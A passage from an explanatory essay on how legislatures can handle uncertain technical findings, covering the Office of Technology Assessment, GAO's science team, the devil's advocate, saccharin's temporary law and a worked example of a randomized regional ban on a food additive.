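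Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* records complaints that the office's reports were slow and sometimes biased, and that they duplicated other bodies' work. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the office closed because too few members used it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the main motive was to give the new Republican majority moral authority for deeper cuts elsewhere. Both explanations could be right, since an office that few members would miss is easy to cut. The office cost about $22 million a year. Congress closed it even though its warnings about one synthetic fuel programme had saved at least $60 billion, by the foundation's account.

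The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, took over part of the work and set up a science team in 2019. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) counts 32 technology assessments from that team and more than 90 consultations in 2024. The team's subjects have included the forensic algorithms that federal police use. But GAO's budget also depends on Congress. Roll Call reports that House members tried and failed in 2025 to cut it nearly in half. The agency's own request, set out in Brown's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), would leave it with about 10% fewer staff than in 2024.

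Five members of the House introduced a bill in October 2026 to revive the old office under a new name. Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks, but that the bill specifies no funding. Two weeks would be enough to find out whether the additive resembles those in the validation study, but not to test it on rats.

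The UK Parliament's equivalent, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, began in 1989 with donated money and became permanent in 2001. It is much smaller than OTA was, and is best known for briefings of a few pages, which outside experts review before publication. Members can read one before a vote, which partly answers the complaint about slowness. A short summary of existing research would help less with a finding that rests on a pattern no researcher has described. To assess such a finding, the office would need staff who could run the AI system and test it on additives with known effects.

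### Paying someone to object

A legislature could also employ someone to argue against every finding, whichever side it helped. The usual model is the Catholic Church's *devil's advocate*, an official who from 1587 had to argue against each proposed saint. Pope John Paul II removed that duty in 1983. He named 482 saints during his papacy, compared with 98 named by all his predecessors since 1900. People sometimes cite the increase as proof that more candidates are approved when nobody has to argue against them.

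The figures don't establish that the reform let more candidates through. Of the 482 new saints, 220 were Korean and Vietnamese martyrs whom earlier popes had beatified, the step before sainthood, when the devil's advocate still had to oppose each case. The Church also halved the number of miracles it usually required and gave local bishops a larger role in investigations, and John Paul II wanted saints from more countries. The office of devil's advocate also still exists, and its holder now chairs the theologians who assess each case. Even if the reform did let more candidates through, nobody can tell whether the old procedure had been stopping false cases or true ones, because there is no independent way to check who is a saint.

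Experiments give the idea modest support. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier studies found that a devil's advocate led to better decisions than expert advice that nobody challenged. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking than people playing devil's advocate.

An official who objected to all 135 "harmful" reports would give legislators no information about which were right, but a limit on the number of objections would help. Suppose the official may challenge only 27 reports and picks 18 false ones and nine true ones. A challenged report then has a 33% chance of being right, and an unchallenged one has a 75% chance. The official would need the power to see the data and order tests, because choosing reports without it would be little better than guessing.

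*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests how to tell whether such a post has real power. The paper, which is mainly about AI companies, argues that a power to stop something is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it. It recommends that organisations publish how many decisions changed after a challenge. A legislature could publish the same figure for its objector, along with how often later evidence supported the objections. Without the second figure, an objector who was usually wrong could look as effective as one who was usually right.

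### Saccharin and laws with an end date

A legislature can also allow for its uncertainty by making a law expire or depend on a measurement. Congress has tried both with the sweetener saccharin. The Delaney Clause of 1958 bars regulators from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. In 1977 a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats fed large amounts of saccharin, and the FDA proposed to ban it.

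Congress responded with a temporary law that blocked the ban for 18 months, required a warning label and commissioned a study from the National Academy of Sciences. Congress then extended the arrangement repeatedly. In 1980, a government study of about 3,000 people with bladder cancer found no overall link, and researchers later showed that the rats' tumours came from a process that does not occur in humans. Congress dropped the warning label in 2000.

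The temporary law kept a useful product on sale while scientists tested the claim, but the warning label lasted 23 years. The Delaney Clause shows the danger of choosing the wrong measurement, because it applied when the product caused cancer in rats, while the public wanted to know whether it caused cancer in people.

A temporary law can also expire before its effects are clear. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons and large magazines for ten years and ordered a study of the effects. Owners could keep and resell the ones they already had, so the supply changed slowly, and researchers could not clearly measure any effect on gun violence before the ban expired.

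### A temporary ban on the additive

To learn whether the additive causes harm, Congress would need a comparison. Suppose it bans the additive for four years in randomly chosen regions covering half the country, and requires hospitals everywhere to report liver disease among people who regularly consumed the additive before the ban. As in the earlier example, 200 of these people nationwide would fall ill without the additive, and 300 would fall ill with it if it is harmful. If the additive is harmful, there would be about 100 cases in the regions with the ban and 150 in the others. If it is harmless, there would be about 100 in each.

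The law could state in advance that at least 25 more cases in the regions without the ban than in those with it will count as evidence of harm. If the regions otherwise differ only by chance, a harmful additive would produce a difference that large about 95% of the time, and a harmless one about 4% of the time. Reaching the threshold would therefore raise the probability of harm from 67% to about 98%, while missing it would lower the probability to about 10%. Nobody would have to understand how the AI system reached its finding. Real regions differ in other ways, so a real trial would probably need more cases.

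Half the country keeps eating the additive, so if it is harmful, about 50 people will fall ill whom a nationwide ban would have protected. But under a nationwide ban, researchers could compare the number of cases only with earlier years, and other causes of liver disease, such as drinking, might have changed since then.

The law also has to cover missing data. The manufacturer would gain by withholding its sales records if the ban lapsed automatically after four years, but a competitor might gain from delay if the ban continued until the results arrived. Congress could extend the ban if the manufacturer withheld data and end it if the government failed to finish the analysis.

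### Late harms and decisions that nobody can undo

This approach fails if the illness takes decades to appear. If only a tenth of the extra cases showed up within four years, a harmful additive would exceed the 25-case mark only about 9% of the time. A negative result would lower the probability of harm from 67% to about 66%, yet the law would still allow the additive back on sale. Asbestos would have passed such a test, because the cancers it causes usually take decades to develop. Congress could measure early signs such as liver enzymes instead, but it would then have to trust that those signs predict disease.

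Project Euthyna's *House votes 401-0 to let CBO count long-term savings* (2026) describes a bill, now before the Senate, that would let the Congressional Budget Office estimate the savings from preventive health care up to 30 years ahead. Bureaucracy Times' *A 30-Year Savings Estimate That Counts for Nothing, by Design* (2026) points out that Congress could not use those estimates to enforce its budget rules. The restriction is sensible, because most of the members who relied on a 30-year forecast will have left office by the time anyone can check it against the actual results.

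An expiry date is also useless if the decision can't be undone. If Congress allowed a company to release an engineered insect that spreads by itself, letting the permission lapse would not remove the insects. Even the temporary ban could bankrupt a small manufacturer that made nothing else, and its factory would not reopen if the additive were found harmless four years later. Congress could compensate the manufacturer for a mistaken ban, which would probably cost less than treating the people harmed if the additive were mistakenly left on sale. Compensation would not remove the insects, so Congress would have to demand evidence before they were released.
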